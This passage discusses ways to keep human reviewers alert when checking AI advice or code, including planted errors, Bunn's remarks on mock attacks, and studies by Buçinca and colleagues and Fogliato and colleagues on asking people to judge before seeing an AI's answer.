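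Planted cases take up reviewers' time and tend to produce more false alarms, because people who expect targets report more of them. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Bunn saw a similar weakness in mock attacks, where guards know when the exercise is happening. He recommended that people independent of the guard force design the attacks. With code, somebody also has to make sure that a planted error never reaches the finished product.

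Finally, people can commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting an AI's advice. Designs that made people think first, for example by asking them to decide before the advice appeared, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

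Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's is unpopular, takes longer and can make them stubborn. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An organisation could limit these drawbacks by asking for a judgement first in only a random sample of cases. The sample would also show how often the person and the AI miss the same errors, which the organisation needs to know before it multiplies their miss rates to estimate how many errors both will miss.
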